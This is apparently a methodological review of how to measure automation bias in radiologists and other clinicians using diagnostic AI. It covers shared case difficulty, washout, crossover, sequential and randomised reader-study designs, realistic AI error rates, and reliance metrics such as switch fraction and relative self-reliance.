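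In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) argue that the correction for accuracy may go too far. They instead correlate how strongly two observers' internal evidence favours each answer, which they estimate from neural recordings and network activations. Reader studies do not have these data, but asking readers for a graded suspicion score and comparing it with the AI's might be a workable substitute.

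### Cases that are hard for both

Error consistency corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and it assumes that every case is equally difficult, though real cases vary in difficulty. A radiologist and an AI can independently miss a cancer hidden by dense tissue, and the shared miss then looks as if the AI influenced the radiologist.

Two studies measured how much this matters by also testing clinicians without AI. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. The researchers picked images so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them, and randomly assigned which ones each physician read without help. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked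 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. The table below gives the clinicians' accuracy in each study.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon and colleagues, no AI shown | 45% | 24% | 21 points |
| Solomon and colleagues, AI shown | 64% | 27% | 37 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, no AI shown | 76% | 62% | 14 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, AI shown | 81% | 50% | 31 points |

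In both studies, roughly half the gap existed before the clinicians saw the AI's answer. They did worse on the cases the AI got wrong because those cases were harder.

The gaps with AI are similar, at 37 and 31 points, but the unaided rows show that the AI's errors had different effects. Among Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 12 points. Among Solomon and colleagues' physicians, wrong predictions did not visibly lower accuracy, and the gap widened because right predictions raised it. Both comparisons are imperfect, because Solomon and colleagues' estimates for wrong predictions have confidence intervals of nearly 30 points, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians always did the unaided cases first.

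Error consistency has this problem too. In Solomon and colleagues' study, it works out to about 0.33 when physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and about 0.17 when they did not. The AI could not have influenced them in the second case, yet error consistency was still above zero.

The overlap can be larger or smaller than this. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had both missed at an earlier screening, although the signs were visible in hindsight. These cancers were also harder for the models, which detected 83% and 80% of them, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that screening had caught.

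The overlap was much greater in a later study of skin images. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) selected 190 images that all their AI models had misclassified and 80 that all the models had classified correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed them. Kappa between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the reference diagnosis was 0.61 for the images the models had classified correctly and 0.08 for those they had misclassified. Kappa depends on the mix of diagnoses, which may have differed between the two sets, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to that alone.

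The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images, partly because of poor image quality. Eighteen of the 270 images were too blurred or otherwise poor for them to diagnose easily. Wrong reference labels could add to the effect, because a dermatologist and an AI that both gave the true diagnosis would be counted as making the same error.

A reader can make the same error as the AI without being influenced by it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The researchers examined 93 errors that matched the AI's as possible automation bias. In 81 of them, the pathologist had already been wrong without AI, and only 12 were changes from a right answer to a wrong one. In some of the 81, the pathologist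 may have switched from one wrong diagnosis to another, but counting all 93 errors as harm from AI would greatly exaggerate that harm.

Hospitals can measure shared difficulty before they start using an AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit for large language models in which clinicians record their diagnoses before seeing the model's. In its worked example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

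The clinician and the model are both right or both wrong in 86% of cases, compared with the 84.4% expected if their errors were independent, and error consistency is only 0.10. These overall figures almost hide the errors that the two share. When errors are rare, researchers should therefore report the number of shared errors as well as a single summary score.

When errors are rare, audits also need very large samples. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass that test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

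### Wrong suggestions on the same eight breasts

The mammography experiment avoids one source of shared difficulty. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an algorithm's output, so the eight breasts with wrong suggestions were not necessarily especially hard to read.

Every radiologist who opened the suggestions saw the wrong ones on the same eight breasts, so the drop in accuracy from 78% to 28% could partly reflect differences between the breasts as well as between the suggestions. Adding more radiologists would not separate the two effects, because they would all see wrong suggestions on the same eight breasts. The BI-RADS scale also limits which errors are possible. For example, a suggestion cannot be too high for a breast whose reference category is 5, so the breasts with wrong suggestions cannot be a random sample of all 30.

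The direction of the radiologists' mistakes is better evidence of influence. Of their 530 errors after wrong suggestions, 482 (91%) were in the same direction as the AI's. If those breasts had only been difficult to read, one might expect more of the errors to be in the opposite direction.

Even this is not conclusive, because many radiologists would underrate a faint abnormality without any prompting, and a researcher who wants a believable wrong suggestion might well choose a mistake that people already tend to make. Randomly assigning which radiologists see the wrong suggestion for a given breast would show whether they followed it or would have made the same mistake anyway.

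### Estimating agreement without the AI

Radiologists in the mammography experiment made about 440 decisions without opening the AI suggestion, and 61% were right. Judging from the published shares of each kind of error, about 21% were too high and about 18% too low.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often the radiologists would have agreed with the AI if it had not influenced them. Suppose all the radiologists, reading without AI, would have been right 61% of the time on every kind of breast. They would then have matched 61% of the right suggestions. Half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half too low, so the radiologists' errors would have matched about 20% of them by coincidence.

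agreement without influence = (0.733 × 0.61) + (0.267 × 0.20) ≈ 50%

The observed agreement was 75%. On these assumptions, 50 percentage points of that would have arisen without the AI's influence, which would account for the other 25.

The 61% is the weak point because radiologists chose when to leave the suggestion closed, and the breasts they got right without it were mostly clear-cut. Those correct decisions took 63 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for all tasks. If radiologists skipped the AI when a case looked easy, 61% overstates how well they would have done without it on the full set. But their wrong decisions without the suggestion were also quick, averaging 59 seconds when too high and 67 seconds when too low, so 61% could be too low if some radiologists were rushing.

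The mix of radiologists also varied between groups. The share of correct decisions without the suggestion ranged from 1% in the group that watched a positive video about AI to 27% in the group that had no heatmaps or other explanations.

Some of these readings were also not truly unaided. Radiologists looked at the heatmap but not the suggestion in 8% of tasks, and at neither in another 8%. So in about half of the tasks where they left the suggestion closed, they still saw which areas the AI had supposedly marked as suspicious.

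The result depends considerably on the assumptions. If unaided radiologists would have matched 70% of the right suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones, agreement without influence would be 62%, leaving 13 percentage points to explain. If they would have matched 50% and 25%, it would be 43%, leaving 32 points.

Radiologists could even have reached the full 75% agreement without being influenced by the AI. Unaided, they would need to have been right about 78% of the breasts with right suggestions and 28% of those with wrong ones, and to have made the AI's type of error on 65% of the breasts with wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy would then be 65%, only four points above the 61%. This is unlikely, because the researchers would need to have placed their wrong suggestions almost exactly where radiologists would have made the same mistakes, but only unaided readings of those eight breasts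 could rule it out, not overall accuracy.

### Rising agreement in hospital records

Hospital records pose the same problem on a much larger scale. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied an AI that checks chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A US hospital system introduced it at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The AI moved suspicious scans to the top of the radiologists' queue and displayed an orange alert. The study covers 62,915 scans from the period when the AI was in use.

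| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI did not | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The 97% appears to be an average across radiologists; counting every scan equally, the table gives 98%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

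A simpler explanation for the different percentages is that negative AI results were more than eight times as common as positive ones. Radiologists contradicted the AI about equally often in each direction, in 1.7% and 1.6% of all scans, so disagreements made up a much smaller share of the negative results.

A radiologist and an AI judging independently would produce the same pattern. Suppose that 10% of patients have a clot, and that the radiologist and the AI each correctly classify 98% of patients with a clot and 98% of those without. Even if the AI had no influence on the radiologist, the radiologist would agree with 83% of its positive results and 98% of its negative ones. Overall agreement would be 96% and kappa 0.81, compared with 96.7% and 0.83 in the records.

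The 98% accuracy is an assumption, so this does not show that the radiologists ignored the AI. If the AI and the radiologists were each only 95% accurate and made errors independently, they would agree in 90.5% of cases, leaving about six points of the observed agreement to be explained by shared errors or influence. The records have no reference standard apart from the radiologists' own diagnoses, so nobody can calculate the true accuracies or the error consistency.

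The change over time is harder to dismiss. In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of its negative results throughout.

Such a fall could occur if clots became more common, because more of the AI's positive results would then be correct. But for the two 98% accurate judges, the share of patients with a clot would have to triple, from about 5% to 15%. Radiologists diagnosed a clot on 7% to 14% of scans each month, with no clear trend. The fall also appeared when emergency patients were analyzed separately, so a growing share of emergency scans does not explain it.

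Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from experience. A radiologist who rejects an alert and later discovers that the patient had a clot has good reason to take the next alert more seriously. In that case, the rise in agreement would reflect better decisions.

The researchers also suggest that radiologists may gradually defer more to the AI and check its positive results less carefully. Hospitals may encourage this unintentionally, since a radiologist who overrules an alert and misses a clot could face blame or a lawsuit. Agreement would rise in this case too, but some of the additional diagnoses would be wrong, and some patients would take blood thinners they did not need.

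Changes to the product could also explain the fall. The vendor improved the interface during the study, although the core functions stayed the same. If an update had also made the AI more specific, radiologists would have had fewer false alarms to reject. For judges like those above, raising the AI's specificity from about 95.5% to 98.7% would be enough to explain the whole fall. Researchers could check this, because the AI would then have flagged noticeably fewer scans.

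The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans. If radiologists accepted an extra 18% of those flags and nothing else changed, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot would rise by almost two percentage points. But that share averaged 10.1% before the AI and 10.3% with it. Monthly variation could hide a rise of that size, but it should be visible in yearly averages. If it isn't, something besides the radiologists' willingness to accept alerts must also have changed.

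Follow-up scans do not settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right on the first scan. Among patients who returned within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected a positive AI result, radiologist and AI agreed on the follow-up scan that there was no clot in 65% and that there was one in 31%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients. Doctors also chose whom to scan again, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

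The average rejection rate fell, but trends differed among radiologists. The median radiologist's rate fell from around 20% to zero over five years. Among those who disagreed most, it fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and then rose again to about 50%. Neither learning nor deference alone easily explains that later rise.

How often radiologists examined the alerts does not distinguish between the explanations either. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of the AI's alerts agreed with 91% of its positive results, while those who hovered least often and those who hovered most often each agreed with about 81%. As in the mammography experiment, the radiologists chose when to look, and they may have looked more closely at alerts they already doubted.

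To distinguish learning from deference, independent experts could review a sample of the AI's positive results from each year without seeing the AI's output or the original diagnosis. If the radiologists had learned, they would accept more of the real clots while still rejecting the false alarms, whereas if they had become more deferential, they would accept more of both.

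## Choosing a design that isolates the influence of the AI

Hospital records show only what radiologists decided after the AI had given its result. In a reader study, researchers choose who sees which suggestion, so they can also find out what readers would have decided without it (D₀, the quantity missing from the mammography experiment). Some studies never measure D₀. Others have the same readers interpret the cases twice, weeks apart, or record a decision just before the suggestion appears. Researchers can also estimate D₀ by giving different readers different advice on the same case.

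### Planted errors without unaided reading

The experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues has the simplest design, with planted errors and no group that read without AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested BI-RADS categories came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

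The table shows how often each group chose the right category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
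| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These gaps measure the effect of the suggestions only if the radiologists would have done equally well on both sets of mammograms without AI. In their abstract, Dratsch and colleagues refer to 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion and do not mention that the set varied between readers, so every reader probably saw wrong suggestions on the same 12. If so, those 12 may have been harder than the other 28, which is the same weakness as in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues.

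Differences in case difficulty are unlikely to explain gaps this large. If they did, inexperienced radiologists reading alone would be right on about four-fifths of the 28 cases and only one-fifth of the 12. Clinicians tested without AI were 21 percentage points less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong in Solomon and colleagues' study, and 14 points less accurate in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Subtracting 21 points from the inexperienced radiologists' gap would still leave about 39. The AI's suggestions therefore very probably influenced these radiologists, but the study cannot show by how much.

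The design also can't separate the benefit of right suggestions from the harm of wrong ones, and the balance between them would matter a lot to a hospital. A gap of 60 points could mean that right suggestions raised accuracy by 10 points and wrong ones lowered it by 50, or that right ones raised it by 30 and wrong ones lowered it by 30.

The order of the cases can also confound the results. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a radiologist who noticed an early AI error might have trusted later suggestions less. Because everyone saw the mammograms in the same order, researchers cannot separate the effect of that lost trust from the effect of the later mammograms' features. Shuffling the order for each reader would solve this without any drawback.

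### Reading the same cases twice

Researchers can measure D₀ by having the same readers interpret the same cases with and without AI. They leave a gap of several weeks, called a washout, so that readers forget the cases. A cancer hidden by dense tissue is equally hard to see both times, so case difficulty doesn't distort the comparison.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues used this design in *Automation bias in action* (full study in *Radiology*, July 2026). Their ten readers came from the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something on 14 normal mammograms. It was right about the other 26 cancers and six normal mammograms.

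| Median reader | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for the 14 normal mammograms the AI marked | 21% | 39% |

The median reader went from finding ten of the 14 missed cancers to finding five or six. This drop is much stronger evidence of harm than a comparison between different sets of cases, because the same readers had found many of these cancers before.

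The second row is surprising because false marks on normal mammograms should have led to more false alarms, but the readers raised fewer. One possible reason is that the software displayed every region scoring at least 10 out of 100, so some marks indicated only mild suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall without AI, and only two did so with AI. A reader who had already noticed something odd may have found a score of 35 reassuring. Researchers who count such a mark as a wrong suggestion should also consider how readers might interpret its score.

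Another possible reason is that the unaided round always came first, so the comparison includes anything else that changed over those six weeks. If the readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is what happened. Reluctance alone seems unlikely to account for a fall of 32 points. Researchers can test for it by looking at the 26 cancers that the AI marked, because reluctance would lower sensitivity for those too.

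An earlier study with the same order found a similar pattern. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with AI from the same company. Individual readings changed from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only six times. Ordinary day-to-day variation would produce changes in both directions, so something else made these radiologists recall fewer women. It was probably the AI, but because the readings with AI always came second, something else that changed between the two sessions could have contributed.

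### Reversing the order for half the cases

A crossover design deals with this doubt. Readers interpret half the cases with AI in the first session and the other half with AI in the second. Suppose that AI changes a reader's average rating by *e*, and that being in the second session changes it by *s*. Then

fixed order, AI second: measured change = *e* + *s*

crossover: measured change = ½(*e* + *s*) + ½(*e* − *s*) = *e*

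*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* used a crossover design. Nine readers interpreted 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, and in each session they had AI for one set of scans but not the other. Ten scans had at least one false AI mark. To build trust, the readers were first shown five examples in which the AI had correctly found an aneurysm.

The readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present). They gave the falsely marked places the lowest rating in 56 of 90 readings (62%) without AI and 40 (44%) with it. The three least experienced readers accounted for 12 of the 16 fewer lowest ratings. Recommendations for a follow-up MRI at those places rose from 24 to 36 with AI, though the change in recommendations across all nine readers was not statistically significant.

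A yes-or-no outcome could have hidden this influence. Specificity across all nine readers was 79% both with and without AI. The researchers counted ratings of 1 and 2 as "absent", so a reader could become less sure, moving from "certainly not present" to "likely not present", without changing specificity. Graded ratings are worth collecting even when the clinical decision is yes or no.

The crossover was slightly unbalanced, because one set had four scans with false marks and the other had six. If every reader took the sets in the same order, the measured change would be *e* plus or minus 0.2*s*, so the crossover would still remove most of the order effect. The bigger limitation is that the researchers tested only false alarms. They included no aneurysms that the AI had missed, and many of their readers trusted the software to be highly sensitive.

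Some researchers prefer a fixed order, with the unaided reading first, because a reader who has seen the AI's marks may remember them during a later unaided reading. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) used this order for that reason. Its researchers concede that radiologists may have remembered some lesions across the two-week washout, and that a crossover would have given more protection.

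A crossover design is usually better than a fixed reading order for measuring the AI's influence. Readers' memory of the AI's marks would tend to make their two readings more alike, so the influence would look smaller. An order effect could bias the result in either direction, so researchers who use a fixed order cannot tell whether they have overestimated or underestimated the influence.

No washout design can identify which individual decisions the AI changed, because radiologists sometimes change their answers when they reread a case without AI. With AI, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, but some of those changes would have happened anyway. Having the radiologists read some of the cases a second time without AI would show how many.

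### Using gaze to see how the AI changes a reading

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) a second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the normal mammograms that the AI falsely marked, fixations were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56 seconds). AuntMinnie reports this second result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, give it for the normal mammograms.

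Hall quotes the researchers as finding changes in visual search only when the AI was wrong. Familiarity could make anyone search faster the second time, but it should have affected every case, so the finding supports the view that the AI's errors changed how people looked.

The changes were tiny, however. The median reading took 25 seconds when the AI displayed no marks, and the difference in fixation rate over that time amounts to less than one fixation. That alone seems unlikely to explain why readers missed almost half the cancers they had found before. They may have looked at some of those cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. The time each reader spent looking at the cancer itself would be more informative than the average over the whole image.

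*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found a benefit from a similar change in behaviour. Radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The two results are compatible because concentrating on what the AI marks saves effort when the AI marks the cancer, but leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

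### Recording a decision before the AI appears

In sequential reading, the radiologist records an unaided decision (D₀) on each case moments before the AI suggestion appears. Researchers therefore need no washout period and don't have to worry about memory or day-to-day variation. They can also see exactly which decisions changed.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may change how readers respond to it. Someone who has just chosen category 3 may be reluctant to change it, so the study may underestimate the AI's influence in a clinic where the suggestion is visible from the start. The effect may be small. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when it came before their own reading and 33.9% when it came after.

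Sequential reading also gives radiologists a second look at each image. On that second look, a radiologist may notice a faint mass and change the answer for reasons unrelated to the AI. Researchers can measure this effect by including some cases in which radiologists have the same chance to revise but receive no suggestion. They can then subtract the revision rate in those cases from the rate in cases with a suggestion.

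A more basic limitation of sequential reading is that the reader has already finished searching the image when the suggestion appears. If an AI does harm by discouraging readers from searching unmarked areas, a sequential study will mostly fail to detect it. The harm would show up only if a reader who had already found a cancer withdrew the finding because the AI had not marked it. For software that shows its marks from the start, sequential reading therefore measures how readers respond to advice but could badly underestimate how many cancers they will overlook.

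### Randomising which readers see the wrong advice

Researchers can separate the advice from the case by showing some readers the right suggestion and others the wrong one. With two cases, the simplest arrangement is:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the readers, chosen at random | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| The other readers | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |

Each case appears equally often with correct and incorrect AI advice, so a difficult case lowers accuracy equally in both conditions. Each reader also receives both kinds of advice, so differences in skill between readers largely cancel out. No reader sees the same case twice, so memory of an earlier reading can't influence their decision.

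Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used this arrangement for their 15 written breast cases. On the five cancer cases, residents in their first three years recommended the right management in 23 of 25 decisions when the AI estimate was right and in 12 of 25 when it was wrong. Both sets of decisions covered the same cancers, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the drop. Chance could still explain part of it, because only about five of these residents judged each version of a case.

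Comparing right advice with wrong advice still doesn't separate help from harm. For that, researchers need a third version of each case with no advice, also assigned at random:

benefit of right advice = accuracy with right advice − accuracy with no advice

harm of wrong advice = accuracy with no advice − accuracy with wrong advice

This gives the average influence across readers but not D₀ for any one reader, because each reader sees only one version of each case.

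Random assignment usually makes a study less realistic. The residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study read descriptions instead of images. They rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5, giving correct estimates a median of 4 and incorrect ones a median of 2, so they often sensed when an estimate was wrong. The features that mislead a real AI may mislead people as well, which would make its errors harder to notice than invented ones. To keep the errors realistic, researchers could collect cases that a real AI got wrong, show its actual output to half the readers and show a corrected version to the rest.

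Researchers can also randomise whole readers instead of individual cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, received either unaltered suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately. This design measures the overall effect of an unreliable system, including any loss of trust that carries over from one case to the next. When researchers randomise case by case, they usually must assume that an error on one case does not change how readers treat the others.

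None of these comparisons shows that the advice was influential because it came from an AI. In an experiment described in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A study of attitudes to AI in particular therefore needs to randomise the label as well as the advice.

### How often the AI should be wrong

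All of these designs need enough wrong suggestions to study. An AI that is 95% accurate will make only about five errors in 100 cases, too few to show much about how people respond to them, so investigators add more. The AI's suggestions were wrong 27% of the time in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study and 30% of the time in Dratsch and colleagues' main set. The AI was wrong in 47% of cases in Taib and colleagues' study, and half the scans in the aneurysm study had a false mark.

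Systems in screening programmes are wrong less often. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on past screening examinations from 115,973 British women. Its sensitivity was 54.1% and its specificity 94.3%. The sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that the original radiologists had not detected. These figures imply that the AI was wrong for roughly 6% of the women and that nearly nine in ten of its errors were false alarms.

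Laboratories and clinics differ both in the AI's overall error rate and in how often a positive or negative AI result is wrong, and the second difference is the one that matters to a reader.

| | Taib and colleagues' test set | Google's AI in screened women |
|---|---|---|
| All AI results that were wrong | 47% | 6% |
| Positive AI results that were wrong | 35% | 86% |
| Negative AI results that were wrong | 70% | 0.8% |

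In the test set, 14 of the 20 negative AI results concerned a woman with cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the screened population. A radiologist who accepted negative results without much thought would therefore usually be wrong in the test set but rarely in the clinic. Accepting positive results this way would be riskier in the clinic than in the test set, because most of the AI's positive results in the clinic are false.

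The aneurysm study shows the same reversal. Its researchers estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, the AI would raise a false alarm in about 16% of examinations, compared with 50% in their test set. But only about one in ten of its positive results would be right, compared with about half in the test set. (They give 11.3%, which is the ratio of true to false alarms; the share of alarms that are true is 10.1%.) Readers in a clinic might therefore learn to doubt the AI's marks more than readers in the study had reason to.

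The planted rates of 27% and 30% are not directly comparable with the 6% either, because they are for errors in choosing one of five BI-RADS categories, whereas Google's AI only had to decide whether to recall a woman. An AI that suggested exact categories would probably be wrong more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes Dratsch and colleagues' rate as far above that of systems in clinical use, which may be true for recall decisions but is less certain for exact categories.

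A deployed system's error rate can change. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at two screening services, it initially recommended recall for 11.3% and 12.3% of women, two to three times the rates of the first human readers. Fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening found, so almost all those recommendations were false alarms. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A reader study with a single error rate cannot show how radiologists would respond to such a change. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good AI may overlook a change in its performance after an update.

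### Adding cancers changes the readers too

The share of cancers in the case set can change how people read even before they see any AI output. Half of the 758 mammograms in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study came from women with cancer. The researchers could compare the study readings with the decisions the original radiologists made about the same mammograms in routine screening.

| Decision after double reading and discussion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy women recalled |
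|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 6 of 379 |
| Reader study without AI | 81% | 67% | 124 of 379 |
| Reader study with AI | 75% | 86% | 53 of 379 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how many cancers there were and became more willing to recall patients. The use of different radiologists may also have contributed, and the lack of earlier mammograms and patient histories probably caused some of the extra false alarms.

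The measured effect of the AI depends on the baseline. Compared with unaided reading in the study, AI lowered sensitivity by six percentage points and raised specificity by 19. But radiologists in routine screening had recalled only six of the healthy women, so AI could have prevented very few false alarms there. A large gain in specificity in a cancer-rich test set may mostly come from the AI preventing false alarms that the test set itself caused.

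### What a laboratory error rate can predict

A laboratory study can estimate how readers respond when a suggestion is wrong. To predict how many patients this would affect, researchers must also know how often the AI is wrong in practice.

As a rough example, Google's AI missed about 76 of the 876 cancers that the original radiologists had found at screening. If radiologists using it became 32 percentage points less likely to find those 76, as Taib and colleagues' readers did with cancers their AI had missed, they would miss about 24 of them in 115,973 women, or 21 per 100,000. The real number could be much lower, because a second reader might find some of those cancers, or higher, because radiologists who rarely see the AI fail might trust it more than Taib and colleagues' readers did.

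The calculation leaves out the cancers that radiologists would find only because of the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in MASAI, the trial of AI-supported breast screening, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a gain of 140 per 100,000. MASAI used a different AI and a different way of working, so the two numbers can't simply be subtracted. But they do show that a programme could find more cancers overall despite a large drop in accuracy on planted errors.

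Researchers could also make the laboratory rate more realistic, but this is hardest for missed cancers. At the rate in Kelly and colleagues' data, one reader would have to interpret about 1,800 mammograms to encounter 14 missed cancers, which would take more than 12 hours at 25 seconds per mammogram.

Random assignment can avoid this problem, because each reader can see only a few errors while the study as a whole collects many. If each of the 92 radiologists in the mammography experiment had seen wrong suggestions for two randomly chosen breasts out of 30, the AI's error rate would have been about 7%. The researchers would still have had 184 decisions with a wrong suggestion, spread over all 30 breasts. That is a quarter of the actual 736, so the estimate would be less precise, but it would no longer depend on which eight breasts they had picked.

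### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Suitable design | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Do decisions vary with the suggestion? | Planted errors, no unaided reading | Cases with wrong suggestions may be harder |
| How does having the AI change average performance? | Crossover with a washout | Readers may remember cases or AI marks |
| Which answers do readers change after seeing the suggestion? | Sequential reading, with some cases that offer a second look but no suggestion | Readers have already searched the image and committed to an answer |
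| How much does right or wrong advice change decisions on the same case? | Randomly assigned right, wrong or no advice | Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Does the AI help patients overall? | Randomised trial in routine care | It does not show which decisions the AI changed |

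## Measuring changes of mind after the AI suggestion appears

A sequential study records each reader's answer before and after the AI suggestion appears, so researchers can count how often readers switched to the AI's answer and whether they were right to switch. However, committing to a first answer may make readers less likely to change it.

Most of this section uses an invented example. For each of 100 women, a reader looks at her mammograms and decides whether to recall her, then sees the AI's decision and may revise their own.

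| First answers | Cases | Reader switched to the AI's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and AI both right | 66 | – | 66 |
| Only the AI right | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the reader right | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 6 | – | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 82 |

Agreement between the reader and the AI rises from 72%, which includes the six cases where both are wrong, to 89%. The reader's accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, still below the AI's 85%.

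### Counting the switches

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for the usual measures. The simplest is the switch fraction:

switch fraction = (switches to the AI's answer) ÷ (cases of initial disagreement) = 17 ÷ 28 ≈ 61%

The other two, from Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, divide the disagreements by who was right.

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected by right advice) ÷ (cases where only the AI was right at first) = 12 ÷ 19 ≈ 63%

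relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept against wrong advice) ÷ (cases where only the reader was right at first) = 4 ÷ 9 ≈ 44%

Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used relative AI reliance, nine used relative self-reliance and eight used the switch fraction.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are meaningful only together, because a reader who adopts every suggestion scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a reader who ignores the AI scores the reverse. The invented reader accepted 63% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. This would not have been visible from the 89% agreement or the 61% switch fraction.

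He and colleagues also calculate accuracy within the disagreements as (12 + 4) ÷ 28, or 57%. The AI was right in 19 of those 28 cases, or 68%.

These denominators can be much smaller than the total number of cases. The reader was right and the AI wrong in only nine of the hundred cases, so the estimate of relative self-reliance, four out of nine, has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 73%. A usable estimate would require many more cases or many more AI errors.

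A related approach replaces the proportions with odds ratios. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two from the "technology dominance" framework of Cabitza and colleagues. Both compare a harmful response to the AI with a beneficial one, and both use all 100 cases to calculate the odds:

automation bias = (5 ÷ 95) ÷ (4 ÷ 96) ≈ 1.26

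detrimental algorithmic aversion = (7 ÷ 93) ÷ (12 ÷ 88) ≈ 0.55

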